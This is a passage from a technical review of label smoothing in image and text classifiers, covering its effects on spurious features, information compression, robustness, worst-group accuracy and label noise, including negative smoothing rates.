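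They also plotted decision boundaries for a two-dimensional version with 500 points, where one coordinate was fixed at 0.1y and the other was uniform between y and 10y. The classifier trained with α = 0.1 relied much more on the fixed coordinate than one trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, but it still used the variable coordinate to some extent. They attribute this remaining use to the finite sample and the limited training time.

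### Mixup and squared error

Mixup trains a network on blends of pairs of images and their labels. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1, adds λ times one image to 1 − λ times another, and blends their labels in the same proportions. Like label smoothing, it therefore trains the network to make predictions short of certainty. Chidambaram and Ge prove the same bound on ‖w_o‖ for Mixup with any symmetric distribution of λ, except those that leave the images unmixed.

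The proof is harder for Mixup because the best logit for a blend of two classes is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), which is not linear in λ. A linear classifier's average logit is linear in λ, so no single weight vector can match every target. Chidambaram and Ge show that the best compromise can use the background alone. For a fixed λ and pair of classes, variation in the logits adds to the loss, and a steady background causes almost no variation. In their two-dimensional plots, Mixup's boundary also leaned towards the fixed coordinate, though less than label smoothing's.

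Label smoothing and Mixup don't always change the decision boundary. Chidambaram and Ge point to earlier work in which hard labels and Mixup give the same solution on Gaussian data. Their own theorems exclude this case because Gaussian inputs are unbounded. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that for least-squares problems, smoothing multiplies the whole solution by 1 − α and Mixup leaves it unchanged, so neither moves the boundary.

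Squared error can still favour a spurious feature. A least-squares classifier trained on hard labels of +1 and −1 already has a finite target output for every example, so it gives the background and object in the worked example the same 4,000-to-11 weighting. The preference for steady features comes from the finite target, and label smoothing is one way to add such a target to a loss that has none.

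### A bound for any network

For networks in general, Chidambaram and Ge prove a weaker result about the outputs. Let L_min be the smoothed loss when every prediction equals its smoothed target. Then for any classifier and any number of classes,

smoothed loss ≥ L_min + C × V,

where V is the variance of the predicted probabilities within each class, averaged over the classes, and C is a positive constant. To get close to the minimum, a network has to make nearly the same prediction for every image of a class.

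The bound holds with C = ½. The excess loss on one example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the prediction, which by Pinsker's inequality is at least half the squared distance between them. Averaged over a class, the squared distance from the predictions to their fixed target is at least the variance of the predictions.

This derivation does not depend on α, so the same bound holds for hard labels, with L_min = 0, and does not distinguish smoothing from ordinary training. It also does not show which inputs a network uses, because a network that recognizes the cow perfectly and one that recognizes the field perfectly both have constant outputs on the training set. Chidambaram and Ge suggest that the difference comes from limits on the weights. Constant predictions may need very large weights, so a network with weight decay may do better by letting its outputs vary. They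 did not prove this for general networks.

They measured output variance in ResNets trained with weight decay on ordinary CIFAR images, with and without smoothing, using five runs each. Part of any drop in variance comes from mixing the labels with the uniform distribution. If a network kept its hard-label predictions and only mixed them with that distribution at α = 0.1, their variance would fall to 0.81 of its old value. The table includes this value for comparison.

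| Network and dataset | Variance, hard labels | 0.81 × that value | Variance, smoothed | Test error, hard labels | Test error, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.133 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 8.40% | 7.96% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 7.36% | 7.24% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 6.87% | 6.90% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.406 | 0.329 | 0.188 | 31.59% | 28.55% |
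| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.383 | 0.310 | 0.257 | 29.41% | 28.58% |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 0.373 | 0.302 | 0.269 | 28.69% | 27.74% |

Smoothing lowered the variance every time. On CIFAR-10 the automatic effect would account for most of the drop, but on CIFAR-100 the variance fell by much more than that effect would explain. Chidambaram and Ge considered whether the variance falls only because smoothed networks make fewer mistakes. As evidence against this, they cite the ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, where the variance fell although the error did not.

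The variance of the penultimate features changed less consistently. It fell from 198 to 33 in the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but rose from 491 to 2,280 in the ResNet-101, where the standard deviation between runs was as large as the average. These datasets contain no planted spurious feature, so the measurements show how much smoothing compresses the outputs and features, but not which cue a network prefers.

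### One altered pixel

To test whether label smoothing favours a spurious feature, Chidambaram and Ge added one to real images. They reduced CIFAR-10 to "airplane" and "automobile", with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images, and CIFAR-100 to "apple" and "aquarium fish", with 1,000 training and 200 test images. After scaling each colour channel to mean zero and variance one, they replaced the red value of the top-left pixel in every training image with +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They did not add this feature to the test images.

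They trained linear classifiers directly on the pixels for 100 epochs, with five runs at each setting. The sweeps covered 20 evenly spaced values of each hyperparameter:

- weight decay from 0 to 0.1
- smoothing rate α from 0 to 0.75
- Mixup's parameter from 0 to 8, where 0 means no mixing and larger values make even blends more common

Test error was high at every label smoothing rate and every Mixup setting, but significantly lower at every weight decay value above zero. Chidambaram and Ge also compared the size of the weight on the altered pixel with the combined size of all the other weights. They conclude that the classifiers trained with label smoothing or Mixup had learned to rely on the pixel alone.

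Training on hard labels with no regularizer also gave high error, so the experiment shows that smoothing failed to protect the classifier, not that it harmed an otherwise sound one. The high error also fits poorly with the widest-margin corollary, which predicts that unregularized training keeps at least half of the squared weight on the high-variance inputs.

The optimizer may explain it, because Chidambaram and Ge used Adam and the corollary concerns plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the update for each weight, so a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign grows by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient is. At a learning rate of 0.005, the 2,000 training steps could take the pixel's weight to about 10. In training, the planted pixel value is 0.1, so this weight adds only about 1 to the logit. In the test images, the pixel is unaltered and its value is typically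 around 1 in size, so the same weight adds or subtracts about 10 at random.

Chidambaram and Ge report the same outcome for planted values as small as 0.00001. A weight of 10 on such a pixel changes a training logit by 0.0001, too little to help fit the data. At values this small, the error probably comes from how Adam treats a faint but consistent input, not from the theorem's trade-off between steady and variable features.

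### Shaded digits

In their other experiment, Chidambaram and Ge used a more natural spurious feature, the background colour of MNIST digits. In training, each of the ten classes had its own shade. At test time they permuted the shades among the classes, so a network that had learned only the background could not do well. The design adapts a coloured version of MNIST that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a method for learning features that predict the label in every environment.

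The classifier was a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, trained for 20 epochs with the same sweeps. As before, smoothing and Mixup had high test error at all settings, and weight decay had significantly lower error at every value above zero. The smoothing sweep starts at α = 0, so the high-error settings again include hard labels without a regularizer. The result extends the observation to a nonlinear network with ten classes, which the linear theorems do not cover.

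Chidambaram and Ge kept the intensity of the background shades to 16 or less out of 255, so the backgrounds are very dark and hard to tell apart by eye. They state that label smoothing and Mixup fail with or without this limit, but that weight decay succeeds only with it, because the digit then has much larger pixel values than the background.

That limit matters in the worked example if the background is as strong as the object, at y(1 ± 0.005) instead of y(0.1 ± 0.005). The widest-margin direction then becomes (0.995, 0.7), and flipping the background makes every prediction wrong, as it does with smoothing. Grass in a photograph of a cow is as bright as the cow and often covers more pixels. For backgrounds like that, neither the theorem nor the experiment gives a reason to expect hard labels with weight decay to do better than smoothing.

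### Smoothing together with weight decay

Most image networks use smoothing and weight decay together, whereas the theorems treat them as alternatives. In the worked example, the combination can be solved approximately. Near its minimum the smoothed two-class loss is close to a quadratic with curvature c = (α/2)(1 − α/2), which is 0.0475 at α = 0.1. Adding the penalty (β/2)‖w‖² then makes the weight on each independent feature proportional to

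mean / (variance + β/c).

The extra term β/c matters little for the object, whose variance is 0.09, but it can easily exceed the background's variance of 0.000025. The table gives the resulting weights at α = 0.1.

| Weight decay β | Background weight | Object weight | Predictions correct after the background flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 0.08 | None |
| 0.00001 | 22.9 | 0.6 | None |
| 0.0001 | 8.4 | 1.9 | All |
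| 0.0005 | 2.3 | 2.5 | All |

A weight decay of 0.0005, a common choice, is easily enough here. The background needs a weight of nearly 30 to produce the right logit by itself, while the object needs a weight of about 3, so even a mild penalty on squared weights falls much more heavily on the background. The weight decay required grows with c, and therefore with α. Reaching the same balance takes about four times as much weight decay at α = 0.5 as at α = 0.1.

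The worked example probably gives too optimistic a picture of real images, because its object feature is nearly ideal. A linear classifier on raw pixels separates airplanes from automobiles much less cleanly, so it loses much more by giving up a planted pixel.

Chidambaram and Ge's hard-label sweep used 20 evenly spaced weight decay values between 0 and 0.1, so the smallest one above zero was about 0.005, ten times the common choice of 0.0005. The sweep therefore does not show whether hard labels would have succeeded on the altered-pixel images with a weight decay of 0.0005. Running hard and smoothed labels over the same range of weight decay, starting well below 0.0005, would answer this and show how much weight decay smoothing needs. These runs would take little compute, since the classifiers are linear.

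## When label smoothing makes a network ignore irrelevant inputs

Label smoothing's preference for features that vary little helps when the varying part of an image has nothing to do with the class. For example, if a random object hides part of every photograph, the network does best to ignore it. Label smoothing can make a classifier ignore a cow that varies between images and rely on a constant field instead, so it should also make the classifier ignore the random object. Some experiments have found this effect. They are based on the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000.

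### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a rule for choosing what a representation should keep. Let X be the input, Y the label and T a representation computed from X. I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, or how much one reveals about the other. The rule is to maximize

I(T;Y) subject to I(X;T) ≤ r.

The representation T should carry as much information as possible about the label Y while carrying at most r about the input. The highest possible I(T;Y) for each r forms a curve that no representation can lie above.

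The rule discards two kinds of information. A nuisance factor, such as a random sticker on the lens, affects the input but is independent of the label. A redundant factor is correlated with the label but adds nothing once another factor is known. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) gives the example of cows on green backgrounds and camels on brown ones. The background predicts the animal, but someone who can see the animal's shape learns nothing more from the background.

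### Why smoothed outputs lie on the curve

Kudo defines T as a class drawn at random according to the network's predicted probabilities. The four-step proof assumes that no input appears in the training set with two different labels, and that the model is flexible enough to give each training input any class probabilities.

1. T depends on the label only through the input, so it cannot carry more information about the label than about the input. I(T;Y) is therefore at most I(X;T). It is also at most H(Y), the entropy of the labels.
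2. The smoothed loss reaches its minimum only when the prediction for every training input equals its smoothed target.
3. The target depends only on the label, so once the label is known, T reveals nothing more about the image. Then I(T;Y) = I(X;T), which is the upper limit from step 1.
4. At α = 0, T is the label itself and both quantities equal H(Y). At α = 1, T is pure chance and both are zero. Raising α from 0 to 1 passes through every point in between.

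With ten equally common classes, H(Y) is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The output carries 1.80 nats of information at α = 0.1 and 0.63 at α = 0.5. Kudo trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional Transformer on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, with α between 0 and 0.9. When measured on their training images, all the networks fell on the curve.

The theorem supports less than its name suggests. Hard labels also lie on the curve, at the corner where T equals the label, so their outputs already contain nothing about the training image except its class. Smoothing removes only information about the label beyond that. A hard-label network that replaced its output with a random class one time in ten would be at the same point as a network trained with α = 0.1, but would be no less sensitive to backgrounds. Kudo accepts that trivial solutions exist on the curve and argues that smoothing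 is not one of them, because it improves generalization in practice. That is fair, but the improvement must then come from something other than the position on the curve.

Label smoothing is closely related to the variational information bottleneck, a 2016 method for training networks on the information bottleneck principle. The variational method's loss differs in two ways. Its Kullback–Leibler term has the arguments reversed, as in the confidence penalty, and it takes a logarithm and an average in the opposite order. Kudo calls label smoothing pragmatic because it needs no estimate of mutual information and no change to the network. The variational method can compress any layer, and in some tests it generalized better.

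### Why the result stops at the outputs

The proof does not cover the penultimate features. Because the output is computed from them, they carry at least as much information about the image as the output does, and possibly far more. They could contain a full description of the background in directions that do not affect the prediction, even if the output were perfectly compressed. Kudo acknowledges this limitation and suggests that extending the result to the features will require an analysis of how training proceeds.

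Weight decay would shrink unused directions, but Kudo trained the ResNets without it. Any compression of their features therefore has another cause.

The result also fails when the same image has several labels. If some people label an image "cat" and others "dog", the best smoothed output is a mixture of their answers. This output differs between images of the same class, so step 3 no longer holds. CIFAR-10H contains many people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Instead of training a network, Kudo optimized a table of ten probabilities for each image directly on the bottleneck objective. Some of the resulting tables carried more information about the label than the best output from label smoothing, while keeping the same amount of information about the image, probably because uniform smoothing ignores which classes resemble each other. The same problem would arise with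 medical images that several doctors diagnose differently.

### A random digit over the photograph

Kudo then tested whether smoothing also removes irrelevant information from the features. In Occluded CIFAR, a randomly chosen MNIST digit covers part of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit is unrelated to the photograph's class.

A ResNet-56 learned to classify the photographs with or without label smoothing. A new classifier then predicted the digit from the network's frozen penultimate-layer features. Over five runs, its predictions were much less accurate when the network had been trained with smoothing, so smoothing reduced the information about the digit in those features.

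Label smoothing did not significantly improve the network's accuracy on its own task, classifying the photographs. Kudo suggests that a training recipe tuned for hard labels may have hidden a gain. There may also have been little to improve, because the hard-label network's features kept information about the digit but that information did not interfere with its predictions.

This experiment has the same form as the transfer tests, in which smoothing lowered the accuracy of probes for car models and bird species. The detail lost in those tests was useful, unlike the detail lost here. Smoothing does not take into account which later task the features will be used for, so a drop in probe accuracy shows only that the features contain less detail unrelated to the training labels.

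### Fragments that repeat the label

The second test used a redundant factor. Kudo built a version of Cluttered MNIST in which each 60 × 60 image contains one whole digit and 12 random crops of the same digit. The crops are informative, since a piece of a 7 suggests a 7, but they add no information beyond what the whole digit provides.

Redundant information is harder to measure with a probe because it is correlated with the label. Kudo instead used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the regions of an image that most influence a prediction. For a ResNet-20 trained on hard labels, the maps covered both the fragments and the digit, but with label smoothing (α = 0.1) they covered only the whole digit. The pattern appeared in three training runs, with 20 random images from each.

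The digit 1 was an exception. Its maps spread over the whole image, and smoothing spread them further. A straight stroke could be the original 1 or a crop of a 1 or a 7, so Kudo suggests the network relies on the absence of curves anywhere in the image.

Accuracy was 97.99% with hard labels and 98.05% with smoothing, a difference of six images in 10,000. The fragments in the test images still matched the digit, so relying on them did not hurt accuracy. A more useful test would be to paste in fragments of a different digit. If the smoothed network ignores fragments, its accuracy should drop less than the hard-label network's. Without such a test, the maps are only suggestive evidence that the smoothed network ignores the fragments.

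### Poles, tubes and caps

Grad-CAM attention maps in the *MaxSup* paper suggest that label smoothing can have the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues compared DeiT-Small networks trained on ImageNet. They report that the network trained with label smoothing often focused on unrelated objects, such as poles in a picture of a bird, tubes in one of a goldfish and caps in one of a house finch. It also missed parts of the animals, including a shark's fins and tail. The network trained with MaxSup, their alternative to smoothing, did this less.

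These are a few selected pictures, and Zhou and colleagues give no figures for the precision and recall measurements that they say support them. Their discussion also compares smoothing mainly with MaxSup, which doesn't settle whether smoothing made the maps worse than hard labels would have. Still, ImageNet backgrounds are a much more realistic distraction than scattered pieces of a digit.

Image networks are usually trained on random crops of photographs, some of which miss the labelled object, and this may explain part of the problem. *Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that ordinary smoothing still sets a target probability of 0.9 for the label on such a crop, compared with 1 for hard labels. If a crop of a photograph labelled "bird" contains only a pole and some sky, the network learns to associate poles with birds. The paper smooths more when the object takes up less of the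 crop, which improved its results on object detection and calibration.

### Corrupted images

Zhou and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as blur and noise added. Label smoothing should help on these images if it makes networks ignore irrelevant variation in general.

| Training | Error | Loss on the true label | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
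|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.354 ± 0.015 | 1.819 | 0.260 |
| Label smoothing | 0.359 ± 0.064 | 1.476 | 0.158 |
| MaxSup | 0.362 ± 0.055 | 1.770 | 0.145 |

The figures come from the paper's table; its text gives different values for the last two measures, but the ranking of smoothing and MaxSup is the same. Smoothing did not reduce the error, and the half-point difference is far smaller than the spread between runs. It made the probabilities more realistic, as it usually does on clean images. *RobustART* (2021), a larger comparison of training techniques, also found that smoothing had a comparatively small effect on robustness to natural noise.

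### Adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Most attacks find the change by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To a first approximation, the size of the smallest change that makes class j overtake the correct class y is the gap between their logits divided by the norm of the difference between the logits' gradients.

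*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that smoothing reduces the gradient difference and so protects the network, at least against gradient-based attacks. But smoothing also reduces the logit gap. If it shrank every logit by the same factor, the smallest input change that fools the network would stay the same.

The apparent protection can come from gradient masking, in which an attack fails because the gradients have become uninformative, although nearby adversarial examples still exist. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that smoothing defeated most gradient-based attacks but gave no stable robustness. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately caused gradient masking by combining smoothing with a weak single-step attack during training, and obtained inflated robustness scores. In *RobustART*, smoothing raised robustness to adversarial noise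 in most tests, including from 0.2 to 8.3 for the image network Mixer-B/16, but these gains are hard to interpret because the attack was gradient-based.

Smoothing helps even less when the network already trains on adversarial examples. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) found no further improvement from smoothing. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 helped one architecture by 0.2 points and hurt another by the same amount. Smoothing is therefore a poor defence on its own. Kudo contrasts it with other information bottleneck methods, which do appear to improve adversarial robustness.

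### Worst-group accuracy

The standard tests for spurious features divide the test images into groups and report accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Waterbirds consists of photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, with 4,795 training images. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and a common task is to predict blond hair, which is correlated with gender. A network that relies on the background or on gender can have high average accuracy and still fail on land birds over water or on blond men.

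A literature search found no published test of label smoothing on either benchmark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares five correction methods, none of which is label smoothing. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests weight decay and data augmentation but no other regularization. It found that Mixup, which also softens labels, hurt performance on FMOW, a dataset of satellite images.

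The closest evidence comes from Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and randomly changed some labels to another class, with a new draw for every batch. Averaged over the draws, this is label smoothing. With two classes and a flip probability of 0.2, the average targets are 0.8 and 0.2, the same as at α = 0.4.

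| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, hard labels | Worst group, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair colour | Gender | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| CelebA, pale skin | Gender | 59.6% | 73.8% |
| CelebA, smiling | Gender | 88.6% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 52.3% | 58.2% |
| FairFace, age | Race | 16.9% | 18.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every row, and the gains were largest where hard labels had left a large gap. Average accuracy on hair colour fell only slightly, from 95.1% to 93.8%. On that task, flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 gave worst-group accuracies of 65.7%, 66.9% and 60.6%.

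The flips helped less reliably when combined with Group DRO, a method that uses group labels to focus training on the worst-performing group. They raised its worst-group accuracy from 77.6% to 84.0% on hair colour but lowered it from 72.4% to 70.6% on Waterbirds.

Seo and colleagues also estimated how much the features reveal about gender once the hair colour is known. The estimate fell from 0.435 to 0.286 with flips, so the change was not confined to the last layer. They had found that refitting only the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy on this task by 19 points, so a gain in accuracy alone would not show that the features had changed.

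Their explanation is that label noise weakens a spurious correlation more than a true one. On CelebA, as noise increased, the information that the noisy label shares with gender fell faster than the information it shares with the true label. Noise does not always have this effect. Suppose two classes are equally common and the background matches the true class 90% of the time. Without noise, the background has 53% as much information about the label as the true class has. Flipping a fifth of the labels raises that share to 62%, so the noise weakens the true correlation more.

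It is also unclear, as with the random labels of Cornacchia and colleagues, how much of the benefit comes from the randomness of the draws, which smoothing removes. An easy test would be to run the same five tasks with fixed smoothed targets.

*Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) softens a training label only when a shortcut predicts it with high confidence. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.5%. On two test sets designed to defeat the shortcut, it rose from 55.1% to 60.3% and from 62.2% to 66.9%. These results are not evidence for ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label equally.

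### What the steadiest output requires

Most of these results are consistent with label smoothing favouring whatever input properties let the network give the same output for every image of a class. The network would then ignore distractions when those properties belong to the object, but ignore the object when they belong to the background. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly.

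Label smoothing favours features that vary little within a class because it gives the logits a finite target, so variation in the outputs increases the loss. The random digit in Occluded CIFAR and the scattered fragments in Cluttered MNIST vary from image to image, so using them would make the outputs vary too. The planted pixel and background shades that Chidambaram and Ge used are constant within each class, so label smoothing encourages the network to use them.

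Natural spurious features lie in between because they have exceptions, such as the few cows that stand on beaches. The table shows how much this matters in the earlier example of an object y(1 ± 0.3), with the nearly constant background replaced by one that equals y in most training images and −y in the others. It uses squared error as a stand-in for the smoothed loss and assumes that the exceptions are independent of the object's variation.

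| Training images where the background matches the class | Background's share of the average logit | Correct when the background points to the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | All |
| 95% | 28% | All |
| 97% | 41% | Half |
| 99% | 69% | None |

A background with exceptions in 5% of images is therefore much less harmful than one with exceptions in 1%. This may be why label flips helped on CelebA and Waterbirds, where both kinds of exception occur in training, while smoothing did not protect networks trained on planted features with no exceptions.

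The example does not explain why hard labels did worse than flips on those benchmarks. There, even one exception of each kind makes the widest-margin boundary ignore the background entirely, because the object alone classifies every image. In real images, the object predicts the label less reliably, and a network can fit the few exceptions by memorizing them instead of learning to recognize the object.

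The poles and tubes also fit this inference poorly. Many bird photographs contain no pole, so a pole is not a steady cue for "bird". The inference could still hold if the smoothed network used poles mainly on crops where the bird is hard to see, but the published maps cannot show that. The inference also doesn't cover two equally steady cues, where the outcome probably depends on the strength of each cue and the amount of weight decay.

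This inference could be tested easily with a modified version of Cluttered MNIST. Kudo's fragments are random crops, so they are an inconsistent cue. The modified version would put the same small fragment in the same corner of every image of a 7, while the whole digit still varied with the handwriting. If the inference is right, the smoothed network should rely on the fragment more than the hard-label network does, and lose more accuracy when the fragment changes at test time.

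## When wrong labels call for a positive or a negative smoothing rate

Apart from the random label flips, the experiments so far used mostly correct training labels. Random errors already soften the labels on average, so noisy data may need a different smoothing rate. Some experiments found that smoothing helps on noisy data, often at rates far above the usual 0.1. But a later analysis gives a formula in which the best rate falls as noise rises and soon becomes negative.

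### Noise already smooths the labels

Because symmetric noise replaces a share ρ of the labels with uniform draws, the average target for an image of class y is

(1 − ρ) × one-hot label for y + ρ/K for every class,

which is label smoothing at rate ρ. With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, 64% of dog photographs still have the label "dog" (60% untouched and 4% drawn back by luck), and 4% have each of the other nine labels.

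Label smoothing then shrinks the one-hot part by a further factor of 1 − α. The total rate is

1 − (1 − α)(1 − ρ).

Combining α = 0.1 with ρ = 0.4 gives a total rate of 0.46. The average target for "dog" falls from 0.64 to 0.586, and the target for each other class rises from 0.04 to 0.046. The logit gap that fits these targets shrinks from 2.8 to 2.5.

The true class still has the highest average target for any α and ρ below 1. As Lukasik and colleagues point out, smoothing therefore leaves the ideal decisions unchanged, and the rate can change accuracy only because training sets are finite and networks are imperfect. The arithmetic also assumes that the network sees many similar images whose labels went wrong independently, and that it learns their average target instead of memorizing each label.

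### Undoing the noise

Loss correction uses the noise rates to reverse this softening. The noise matrix T has an entry T_ij for the probability that an image of class i gets the label j. For symmetric noise, T = (1 − ρ)I + (ρ/K)J, where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Let ℓ_j be the loss for the label j. A corrected loss ℓ' should average to the clean loss over the noisy labels:

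Σ_j T_ij ℓ'_j = ℓ_i for every true class i.

The solution is ℓ' = T⁻¹ℓ, which is called backward correction. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) proved in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that it is unbiased whenever T has an inverse.

For symmetric noise, the inverse must have the form aI + bJ. Multiplying it by T gives

(1 − ρ)a I + (b + ρa/K) J,

because J times J is K times J. This equals I if a = 1/(1 − ρ) and b = −ρ/(K(1 − ρ)). The matrix that produces smoothed targets is (1 − α)I + (α/K)J, and the two are identical when

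α = −ρ/(1 − ρ).

Backward correction for symmetric noise is therefore label smoothing at a negative rate. With ρ = 0.4 and ten classes, the rate is −0.667, which gives a target of 1.6 for the given label and about −0.067 for each other class. These targets sum to 1 and can be used in the cross-entropy formula, although they are not probabilities.

Averaging over the noise recovers the clean label. A dog photograph is labeled "dog" 64% of the time, so the average target for "dog" is 0.64 × 1.6 − 0.36 × 0.067 = 1. The average target for "cat" is 0.04 × 1.6 − 0.96 × 0.067 = 0.

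The correction stretches each label away from uniform by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), but this also magnifies the random differences between labels by the same factor. The table shows the target for the true class at ρ = 0.4.

| Smoothing rate | Target when the label is right | Target when it is wrong | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.586 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
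| −0.667 | 1.6 | −0.067 | 1 | 0.80 |

Positive smoothing moves the average target further from the clean label but makes the targets less variable. Backward correction does the opposite, and at ρ = 0.8 its targets are five times as variable as hard labels.

Patrini and colleagues' other method, forward correction, leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. It multiplies the predicted probabilities by the noise matrix before computing the loss, which for symmetric noise gives

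−ln((1 − ρ)p_y + ρ/K),

where y is the given label. The network can then predict "dog" with full confidence, and the loss compares the label with 0.64 for "dog" and 0.04 for each other class. No target is negative, and the loss on a wrong label can never exceed −ln 0.04, about 3.2. Forward correction has the same best solution as training on clean labels, but its average loss differs from the clean loss.

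### Smoothing against loss correction

Lukasik and colleagues put smoothing and backward correction into one framework, in which each method multiplies the vector of losses by a matrix. Up to a constant factor, the two losses are

smoothing: hard-label loss + α/(1 − α) × (cross-entropy with the uniform distribution)

backward correction: hard-label loss − ρ × (cross-entropy with the uniform distribution).

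Smoothing adds what the correction subtracts, so it should make the effect of label noise worse. To test this, they replaced 20% of the training labels with labels drawn uniformly at random and measured accuracy on clean test images. The table gives averages over five runs. The smoothing rate was 0.1, and both corrections assumed ρ = 0.1, half the true rate. The last two columns use a noise matrix estimated from a previously trained network.

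| Dataset and network | Hard labels | Smoothing | Forward | Backward | Forward, estimated matrix | Backward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 57.06% | 60.70% | 61.29% | 53.91% | 57.25% | 55.89% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 54.93% | 59.04% | 60.00% | 52.25% | 55.09% | 55.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 80.44% | 83.95% | 80.78% | 77.23% | 80.33% | 80.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 77.98% | 80.98% | 79.66% | 77.32% | 77.97% | 77.66% |

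Smoothing was 3.0 to 4.1 points more accurate than hard labels. Backward correction, the only unbiased method in theory, lost accuracy in all four rows when it assumed ρ = 0.1. This test is a little unfair because assuming ρ = 0.1 corrects for only half the noise, but using the estimated matrix did not help either. Backward correction beat hard labels when it assumed a noise rate far above the true one.

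Smoothing and forward correction also worked well with rates far above the noise rate. On ImageNet with 20% noise, smoothing raised ResNet-50 accuracy from 70.86% to as much as 71.55%, at α = 0.2, and forward correction reached 73.35% with an assumed ρ of 0.4. The best smoothing rates were higher on CIFAR-100 with more noise.

| Noise rate, CIFAR-100 | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
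|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50.67% | 52.86% | 55.90% | 56.49% | 54.98% |
| 0.6 | 37.58% | 39.43% | 42.39% | 44.38% | 42.35% |

With ρ = 0.6 and α = 0.6, the total rate is 0.84, so the average target for the true class is only about 0.17. Accuracy is still almost seven points higher than with hard labels. The reason must involve how a network fits a finite set of labels, and Lukasik and colleagues suggest that smoothing acts as a regularizer that shrinks the weights.

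As expected, forward and backward correction gave worse calibration than label smoothing. On CIFAR-100 with 20% label noise, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.111 with hard labels, 0.108 with label smoothing at α = 0.1, 0.153 with forward correction and 0.214 with backward correction.

### The rate that matches clean training

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argued that high noise calls for negative rates. Suppose α* is the smoothing rate that works best on clean labels. To reproduce its average target from noisy labels, the total rate has to equal α*:

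1 − (1 − α)(1 − ρ) = α*, so α = 1 − (1 − α*)/(1 − ρ).

The resulting smoothing rate is positive when ρ is below α*, zero when they are equal, and negative when ρ exceeds α*. Setting α* = 0 gives backward correction.

| Noise rate ρ | Matching rate if α* = 0 | If α* = 0.1 | If α* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | −0.67 | −0.5 | 0 |
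| 0.6 | −1.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | −4 | −3.5 | −2 |

If the usual smoothing rate of 0.1 is best on clean data, the matching rate is negative on any dataset with more than 10% symmetric noise.

The matching rate makes the expected loss on noisy labels equal the expected loss on clean ones for every network. But a training set gives each image only one label, so the training loss can differ from the expected loss. Wei and colleagues' bound on this difference grows in proportion to 1 − α when α is negative, so at α = −4 it is five times as large as for hard labels. The matching rate therefore doesn't necessarily produce the most accurate network.

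Wei and colleagues define the noise rate as the probability ε that a label is flipped to a different class. With K classes, ρ = Kε/(K − 1), so ρ is twice ε when there are two classes, and ε = 0.4 gives ρ = 0.44 when there are ten. The figures below use ρ.

AGNews, a collection of news articles on four topics, fits the formula best. Hard labels gave the highest accuracy on clean data, 88.20%, so α* = 0.

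| Noise rate ρ | Matching rate | Accuracy at α = 0.2 | Accuracy with hard labels | Accuracy at the matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | −0.15 | 86.99% | 87.79% | 88.00% |
| 0.27 | −0.36 | 85.67% | 86.80% | 87.75% |
| 0.40 | −0.67 | 83.47% | 85.24% | 87.21% |
| 0.53 | −1.14 | 81.04% | 82.39% | 86.43% |

At the highest noise rate, the matching rate recovered four of the six points that the hard-label classifier had lost to noise. Another rate in the sweep did better only once, by 0.05 points. Positive smoothing was worse than hard labels at every noise level. We would expect this if the classifier learned the average label of similar articles instead of memorizing each one.

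### A loss without a floor

Patrini and colleagues noted that the corrected loss can be negative. The smoothing term, α × (labelled logit − average logit), limits confidence when α is positive, but when α is negative it decreases without limit as the gap between the two logits grows.

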